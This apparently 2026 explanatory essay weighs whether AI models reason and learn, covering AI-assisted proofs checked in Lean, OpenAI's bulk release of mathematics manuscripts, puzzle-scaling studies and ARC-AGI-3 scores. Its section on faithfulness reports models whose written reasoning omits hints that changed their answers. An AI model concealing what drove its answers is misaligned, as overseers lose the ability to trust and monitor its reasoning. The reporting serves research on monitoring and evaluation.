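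In Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Strogatz asked in July 2026 whether this was still true, and Mitchell no longer made the claim. Language models are "trained on everything", at least in fields like mathematics, so it is unclear what transfer to a new domain would mean. Outsiders do not know exactly what the training data contained, so they often cannot tell whether a problem is new to a model. This uncertainty weakens confident claims on both sides.

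Mitchell also "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could achieve so much. A model had recently solved a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way, and Mitchell was willing to call that creative. But the solution reminded Mitchell of a program Douglas Lenat wrote decades earlier, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Mitchell wants to know how many wrong paths the new model followed and how it recognised the right one.

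Mitchell still doubts models' ability to deal with novelty. In a March interview with Benjamin Riley, Mitchell said that dealing with novelty takes world models and the ability to draw analogies, and that language models do not "yet" have that kind of capacity (*Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley, 2026). Mitchell also said that people are not very general either, and that their generality comes more from their place in society than from individual intelligence. This concession supports the case made by Chen and colleagues, who claim only that language models are as general as individual people.

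Mitchell's main complaint about current systems is that their abilities are uneven. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that they "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't". In people, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills. Someone who can solve advanced mathematics problems can almost certainly do a child's homework. Exams designed for people rely on such connections between abilities, which may not exist in a model, so a model's exam results can be misleading.

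The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Sutskever has spent his career building such models, so at least one insider shares this worry.

The results of *Humanity's First Exam* show that the pattern in the essay's examples has not disappeared, although some of the examples are old. One is a 2018 network that tended to classify skin lesions as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, and another concerns GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

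Defenders of AI can reply that an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses does not show a lack of intelligence. Mitchell largely agrees that the systems may have a different, "alien" kind of intelligence. The unevenness is a stronger argument against inferring a model's other abilities from its past successes than against its being intelligent. That argument would fail if success on hard problems predicted success on easier and reworded versions as well in models as it does in people.

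### Whether mathematics is a special case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has not changed his position. He attributes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to resources that few other fields have. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in it. Hundreds of people or more built the library over several years. Marcus sees nothing comparable in medicine, and he expects the library to help little with open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics.

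Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and plan businesses. But the method of searching for an answer with a reliable checker at hand may not carry over to other tasks.

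Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson, arguing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include improving AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that testing makes the methods work, but disagree about how much of the world can be tested. Software has tests, and a chemist can run an experiment, though that costs far more than checking a proof. It is hard to say what the test would be for a contract negotiation.

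The 2024 prediction that Marcus cites was right about where progress would be greatest, but it did not include an estimate of how much there would be. Other forecasts were more specific. When asked in September 2025 whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, Häggström bet on AI.

Marcus makes both of the critics' arguments in the same post, that mathematics is a special case and that current AI is not trustworthy enough for many applications. A discovery of similar importance in a field without proof checkers, made with little human guidance, would count heavily against the first argument, but it would not show that the system could be trusted to prepare a company's tax return.

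### Language and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, in a passage that The Yale Review quotes: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." Despite AI's successes since then, he repeated the claim in November 2026, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

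LeCun acknowledges those successes. In a speech in Seoul in October, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. Most information about the real world is much harder to predict. The word "predictable" does not seem to fit a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. The explanation is more plausible if it means that proofs and programs consist of symbols that follow fixed rules, unlike traffic or a pile of laundry.

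LeCun proposes to build AI around world models, which learn physical laws and causes and can predict the results of an action before it is taken. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta to develop them at a new company, AMI, and considers language models a dead end. He therefore has a commercial interest in this view, as companies that sell language models do in the opposite one.

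Sutskever gave the main reply in 2023, arguing that a network has to learn about the world to predict text about it accurately, so training on language can produce a world model. Mitchell, who quotes this view, accepts that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical world, but thinks the models' strange errors show that any world models they have are unlike ours. LeCun's claim about text alone also does not cover every current system, because developers now train many models on images as well.

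LeCun's favourite evidence is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. The comparison leaves out the years the teenager has already spent seeing, moving and watching traffic, which Chollet's formula would count. Slow learning also does not prevent a machine from eventually driving well, and Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

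The comparison still identifies an ability that people have and current systems lack. LeCun's position would be hard to defend if a robot controlled by a language model could learn an unfamiliar physical job in an afternoon, with no more help than a teenager gets from a driving instructor.

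## Does a correct answer show reasoning?

Marcus, Mitchell and LeCun all accept that language models can answer some very hard questions, but they doubt that whatever produces those answers will work on other problems. The answers alone cannot settle this, because quite different processes can lead to the same correct answer.

### Four explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a test asks how many handshakes there are if ten people each shake hands once with everyone else. The answer is 45. A model might recall it, since many textbooks contain the question. It might use a shortcut, as the text-only model did on the chest X-ray benchmark, and pick the right option from cues in how the test was written. It might search, trying one formula after another and checking each against a group small enough to count. Or it might reason that each of the ten people shakes nine hands, but 10 × 9 counts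 every handshake twice, so the total is 10 × 9 ÷ 2.

Changing the question can show whether a model reasoned or memorised the answer. If the ten people are five couples, and nobody shakes hands with their own partner, the answer falls from 45 to 40. A model that had only memorised the original answer would still give 45.

| Explanation | On a new problem | When one condition changes | On a larger version |
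|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Fails | Gives the old answer | Fails, unless training included that version too |
| Shortcut | Succeeds only if the same cue is present | Follows the cue, even if the right answer has changed | Succeeds only if the cue is still there |
| Search with a checker | Succeeds with enough attempts | Succeeds if the check reflects the change | Needs many more attempts |
| Reasoning that generalises | Can succeed in few attempts | Adjusts the answer | Keeps working, apart from slips in long calculations |

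Search can make a weak system look strong. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and a checker recognises the right one, a thousand attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and five thousand will succeed with probability above 99%. But random text would almost never contain a valid five-page proof, so a system needs good proposals to have even a one in a thousand chance, and reasoning may be what makes them good. Human mathematicians also try many ideas that fail.

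### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Most mathematicians already believed it, so a model that merely answered "true" would not have shown that it could reason. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof, which Claude could not have recalled because no earlier text contained one.

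A shortcut can't explain it either, because Lean checks formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A false step would fail this check even if its wording impressed a human judge.

People can still be misled about what a program has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false, although Lean accepts it as properly written. A different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept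 a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The Lean and Mathlib communities ruled this out for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

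These checks establish that the proof is correct, but not who or what found it. According to Alpöge, the project began with two ideas, one of them new, that worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge steered the work towards a similar situation in the full problem, and Claude then did more and more of the mathematics.

The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method needs a function that vanishes several times at the same point, which mathematicians can test by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so it was unclear how to apply the method to them. The new proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which serves as a substitute for one extra vanishing. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X operations for a sum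 over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expects that length to astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge also admits to a weak grasp of the theory used in the later parts, and announced the result before mastering it. If that is right, Alpöge could not have planned those parts in detail, so Claude did more than fill in the details of a human plan. However, the account comes from one of the two contributors, an employee of the company that makes Claude, and Claude supplied the timeline of the work.

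The theorem is new, but a model could have learned Stepanov's method and the theory of theta lifts from its training text and then combined them. That would still be more than recall, since knowing two methods is very different from knowing how to combine them, and mathematicians also build on published work. But the proof is weaker evidence that a model can manage in a field with few published methods.

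It is also hard to tell how much searching lay behind the result. Claude failed when it was asked earlier to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that the request led it to a smaller result about the zeta function. In one mathematical project of 2026, all 650 ideas from an AI system's first round failed, and most of the 31 million tokens (pieces of text) the system wrote went into searching for a workable approach. These figures partly answer Mitchell's question about how many wrong paths a model follows. They show that search matters a great deal, but search doesn't rule out reasoning, since a mathematician who learned from each of 650 failures would be doing both.

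### The invariant subspace problem

The counterexample that Anthropic released on 2 December 2026 gives a clearer view of how a model used earlier work. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming a space. A rotation of ordinary space about an axis moves most points, but it keeps every point of the axis on the axis. The axis is then an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum physics, must have a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. (They meant complex spaces that are "separable", a condition that keeps them from being too large.)

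The Spanish blog post *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 14 November an internal Claude model found a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The five-page paper builds an operator as a limit of simpler ones, each based on a larger finite-dimensional space than the last, and shows that assuming it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

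Nine days before it had the proof, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. OpenAI's result was about hyperinvariant subspaces. An invariant subspace is one that an operator maps into itself. It is hyperinvariant if the same is true of every operator that commutes with the first, meaning that the order in which the two act makes no difference. An operator can have invariant subspaces without having hyperinvariant ones, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem.

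Claude could not copy OpenAI's construction unchanged, which separates the operator's blocks using projections that commute with the operator. If a projection P commutes with an operator T, then TPx = PTx, so T sends anything in the range of P back into that range. The range of each projection is therefore an invariant subspace, which a counterexample must not have. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations.

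This makes the result a good altered-problem test, although nobody designed it as one. One condition changed, the old solution stopped working, and the model replaced the part that failed. If it had only recalled OpenAI's construction, its answer would have been wrong. But the model still relied heavily on that construction, which was only a month old, and without it might have taken much longer or failed.

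The formal check needed more care than the one for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine confirms that the Lean statement matches the paper's, and it lists small differences between the two. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addresses this gap. The auditors unpacked every definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer is no for the broader class of Banach spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three separate checkers accepted it. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof failed.

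The argument is short enough for people to study its ideas directly, which is much harder with 17 million lines of code. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough of the argument.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often a system succeeds, because failed attempts seldom make the news. Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many problems the system tried.

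In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model with results on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It therefore published results on about 9% of the problems. Counting manuscripts instead would inflate the rate to 18%, because many problems have more than one manuscript.

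The 9% is the share of OpenAI's chosen problems on which the model reported a solution or some progress, and the share it fully solved is smaller. For example, the release includes advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize problems, but not necessarily solutions to all three. The rate would also have been higher on an easier list of problems.

The 9% success rate does not mean that the model reasoned badly on the other 91%, because these were research problems and some may be far beyond any current method. There is also no human rate to compare it with, since nobody gives a mathematician 4,000 research problems and counts the results. The release does show that the model's successes were not limited to one lucky result that took a huge amount of computing power. OpenAI said that the average result took a fraction of the computing power it had used on the Navier–Stokes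 problem.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, Retraction Watch reported. A sign error had undermined an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. The French site Actu Alt Plus reports that the company also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours (*OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA*, 2026). The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this is a lower limit on the share that are flawed, because it counts only the serious errors found in a day.

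None of the withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, while about 45% of the whole set did. But according to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 290 as formally verified, though OpenAI never claimed they were.

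The release reveals less about how the model found its results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. Outside researchers cannot run the model, so they cannot change a condition in one of the problems and see how the model responds.

### What happens when testers alter easy problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple ran that kind of experiment on much easier problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 word problems from a popular school mathematics benchmark into templates, then used a program to change the names and numbers and make 50 versions of each problem. A model that had learned how to solve a problem should do about equally well on all its versions, but the models' scores varied from one set of versions to another and tended to fall when the numbers changed.

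The researchers also added a sentence that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In a problem about picking kiwis, the extra sentence said five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points. Even o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, dropped from about 95% to 77%, though it had lost only about two points when just the names and numbers changed.

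A model that subtracts the small kiwis seems to be taking a shortcut, reacting to the form of the sentence instead of its meaning. A pupil might make the same mistake, because teachers seldom put irrelevant facts in a question. A fair comparison would therefore give people the same problems. The results are also out of date, since they come from 2024 models.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made problems larger instead of rewording them. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

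The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning text, although they had room for more. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

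Part of this collapse is to be expected, because puzzles with more discs take more moves and so give more chances for error. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the number of discs, it will finish five discs without an error about 73% of the time, eight discs about 8% of the time, and ten discs about three times in 100,000. Occasional slips would also explain why supplying the method made little difference, since a method doesn't prevent them. They would not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

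The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that models sometimes said they were cutting the list of moves short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote correct ones for 15 discs. The output limit explains the failures on the largest puzzles well, but not those on the puzzles where the models began to fail. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000.

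Lawsen's other objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted every such case as a failure by the model. This was an error in the test, but it does not explain all the failures, because models also failed on a solvable version with three pairs.

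*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated both puzzles, and its results support the critics on River Crossing but only partly on the Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at about eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages.

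Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues showed how much the surrounding system matters. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they asked a small model for one move per call, gave it the method each time, and had several calls vote on every move. The system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This is strong evidence that slips were a large part of the earlier problem. It does not show that the model could discover the method, because the researchers supplied it.

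Evidence from 2026 models is mixed. The invariant subspace proof required adapting to a changed condition in a far harder problem than any in these tests. But the elementary mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* date from the same year. Some of these, such as the miscounted coffee mugs, may come from misreading the picture rather than poor reasoning.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

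Reading the steps that current models write out may not be enough to tell whether they reasoned, because a model could reach an answer in some other way and then write a plausible argument for it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

One test is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the steps, the model was not relying on them. The study found that models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

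Another test checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They then examined the cases where adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily a more honest one.

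These figures show that, at least for those models, readers cannot treat written reasoning as a full record of how a model reached its answer. They do not show that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. The experiment tested the kind of influence that is easiest to leave out, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without writing anything down. METR repeated the experiment with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a clue was so complicated that the model had to work it out in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it.

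Like the harder clues, a long proof takes more steps than a model can do in a single pass through its network, so the model's working text probably contains much of the work that produced the proof. The finished proof explains why the theorem is true but leaves out the dead ends, as human papers do, so it is poor evidence of how anyone found it. This is still true of a proof that passes Lean's check, because Lean checks whether the steps are valid, not how they were found.

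### How to tell the explanations apart

Recall of the answer and shortcuts are no longer serious explanations for current mathematical results. We don't yet know how much comes from searching with a checker and how much from reasoning that would also work without one. Developers could help to answer this by publishing how many attempts each problem took. If most successes came within a few attempts, the system's proposals must have been good, but if they came only after thousands, more of the success was due to the checker.

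Testers could also remove the checker by asking for proofs in ordinary prose, allowing one attempt, and having experts grade the results. Performance would drop more for a system that depended on Lean to reject its mistakes than for one that could judge its own steps.

Altered problems would be more informative if some of them had no solution. Apple's impossible river crossings could have been a good test if the scoring had rewarded models for saying that the puzzles couldn't be solved. A model that recalls a pattern will tend to list moves anyway. Testers could pair each impossible puzzle with a nearly identical solvable one, so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing.

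A tester could interfere with a model's reasoning on hard problems too, by changing one intermediate result in its working and letting it continue. If the model relies on its steps, it should either carry the change through to the conclusion or identify the error. If it reached the original answer with no sign of the change, that would suggest the answer didn't come from those steps.

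## Do AI systems learn from experience?

A mathematician who finishes a hard proof can usually use something from it on the next problem. Whether a language model can do the same depends on where its experience is stored. People use "learning" for four different processes, which differ in how much the model retains afterwards.

### Training, conversation, notes and new weights

Suppose a retailer puts an agent in charge of refund requests. During the first week, a manager tells the agent that customers who receive a broken kettle don't have to return it.

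Before the agent arrived, training had given the model fluent English and a general idea of how refunds work. Both stay in the weights from one session to the next. The weights can't include the kettle rule, because the manager had not yet told anyone about it when the model was trained.

The manager's instruction goes into the context window, and the model can follow it for the rest of the session. The model may also infer unstated preferences, such as the tone the manager likes, from how the manager rewrites its letters. When the session ends, the harness clears the window. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty window, so the agent again asks for broken kettles to be returned. In a long session, information can be lost earlier, because when the text outgrows the window, the harness either deletes the oldest part or replaces it with a summary, which developers call compaction.

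A harness can also save a note, such as "broken kettle: no return needed", and load it into later sessions. The note helps only if the agent writes it, finds it when another kettle breaks, and applies it correctly, for example by not extending it to a customer who just disliked the kettle. Anything the agent didn't write down is lost, probably including the manager's tone.

The remaining process is a lasting change to the model's weights during use. A program would train the model further on the week's correspondence, so every later session would start with the kettle rule already learned, perhaps along with habits that no note described. But further training can damage older skills, and a wrong lesson in the weights is much harder to find and delete than a wrong line in a file.

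### Puzzles with unstated rules

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules within a single session. In the format that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. A very easy rule might turn every shape with a hole in it red. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers do not help.

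The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested these puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per puzzle. The winning program in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24%, according to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% by November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

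In the game tu93, for example, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, played the game in a setup that let it run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move, and used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

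The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because someone who understands a game quickly wastes few moves. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth 5/15. An agent that matched the baseline on the first three levels and failed the rest would score 6/15, or 40%, while one that finished all five with twice the baseline's actions would score 25%. An agent could score 70% overall by finishing every level with about 20% more actions than the baseline, so the score is not the percentage of games solved.

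The human baseline is also easy to misread. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed at first sight. Humans can solve 100% of the games in that sense, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

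### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. The table shows how scores changed over the next eight months. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the 70.3% figure, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the 79% figure.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup with the provider's memory features |
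|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

ARC Prize also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the setup.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

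OpenAI had complained about this in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at about one character per cell, only about 42 pictures could fit. A person can need 50 actions to complete a single late level. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

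Both the model and its harness therefore contributed to the 100%. At the highest reasoning effort, changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. (The 99.9% in the table came from a run at a lower effort setting.) But a harness with good memory was not enough for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It had similar features in OpenAI's test and still scored only 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the hidden ones Astra played.

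It is less clear which part of the adapter caused the gain. Astra still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting switches the hidden reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to keep, and its handling of long conversations must account for most of the gain.

Some harnesses contain part of the solution. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The Provider Adapter meets that standard because it adds memory without any knowledge of the games. People taking the test could also remember their thoughts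 between moves.

ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, which supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The lower scores show that the model loses part of what it has learned when it has to decide for itself what to write down, even within one short game. The 70% and 79% figures are therefore relevant to any company whose agent depends on notes.

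### How much experience a new game takes

The best model now needs less experience of these games than people do, measured in actions. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even when it could solve the games.

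This comparison counts only moves in the game. A model can reason without a time limit between moves, and its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The number of moves also leaves out the model's training data, which matters more under Chollet's definition of intelligence because that definition takes prior knowledge into account.

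That training may have included similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could prepare a model for the older puzzles. The model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model would have practised nearly every kind of rule.

The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are the benchmark's codes for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

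The foundation published only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 hidden to make such preparation harder. The hidden games' mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of home-made games. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, between one OpenAI model and the next, could reflect better general learning, targeted practice or both, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing the training data.

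Even a model that had practiced on ten thousand small games would have to discover the rules of the next one by playing it, so its score would still be evidence of learning. People who are good at new video games have usually played many old ones too. But if a model learns games fast because it has practiced learning games, its score is a poor guide to how fast it would learn other things, such as a company's accounting system.

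Other models' scores show that this sort of transfer can fail even between closely related tests. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a similar 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.44% on the games.

A little evidence comes from outside the benchmark. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. But this was a single run, and the model had probably read a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*.

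ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of each game, an approach he has long recommended. He called the robustness of that ability "THE key question" and expected many problems on open-ended tasks.

### Carrying lessons from one task to the next

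An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about eight minutes, but an employee also has to remember what went wrong days earlier. Researchers built several benchmarks in 2026 to test this kind of memory, most of which use a chain of related assignments in place of weeks of work.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is one of the largest tests of whether AI systems learn from experience. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. A separate AI agent grades the work against the experts' criteria. The best system passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

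Much of the shortfall that looks like a failure to learn comes from the ladder design, because an agent that fails the second level also forfeits the other three. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish all five levels about 24% of the time (0.75⁵) and clear about 46% of levels overall, which is almost exactly the published result. The best system's success rate may therefore have stayed flat from the first level to the last. If the later levels were harder, a flat rate could be a sign of learning.

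Comparing an agent's performance with and without earlier experience can show whether it learns. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five streams of 100 subtasks, ordered so that skills from earlier subtasks could be useful later. After each subtask, the agent receives feedback and can add or revise stored skills, which it keeps for the rest of the stream. The researchers also run the subtasks independently. If the agent does better in sequence, the difference measures how much its experience helped, apart from the ability it started with.

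*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tries to separate the different ways experience can help an AI agent. Its agents carry out a series of machine learning projects, in which they form hypotheses, edit and run code, and choose a final solution within a fixed budget. The researchers measure how an agent's experience from earlier projects changes its starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result. An agent that copied its old solution into a new project would start further ahead but might not search any better. The difference matters for claims about independent work because a copied solution is useful only while the projects remain alike.

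### Changing the weights

Experiments with stored notes or skills can't show what happens when a model's weights change. The main worry about changing them is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network keeps many skills in the same weights, so an adjustment that improves one skill can worsen another. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing older material into the new training, though this makes every update longer. They can also train only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can change.

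In principle, a tester can easily check whether an update has damaged old skills by repeating the old tests along with the new ones. If a refund agent learned a month of the retailer's habits but got worse at arithmetic, it would have gained little. An agent that updated itself every night would need these tests every night, which is one reason a developer might prefer that it keep notes instead.

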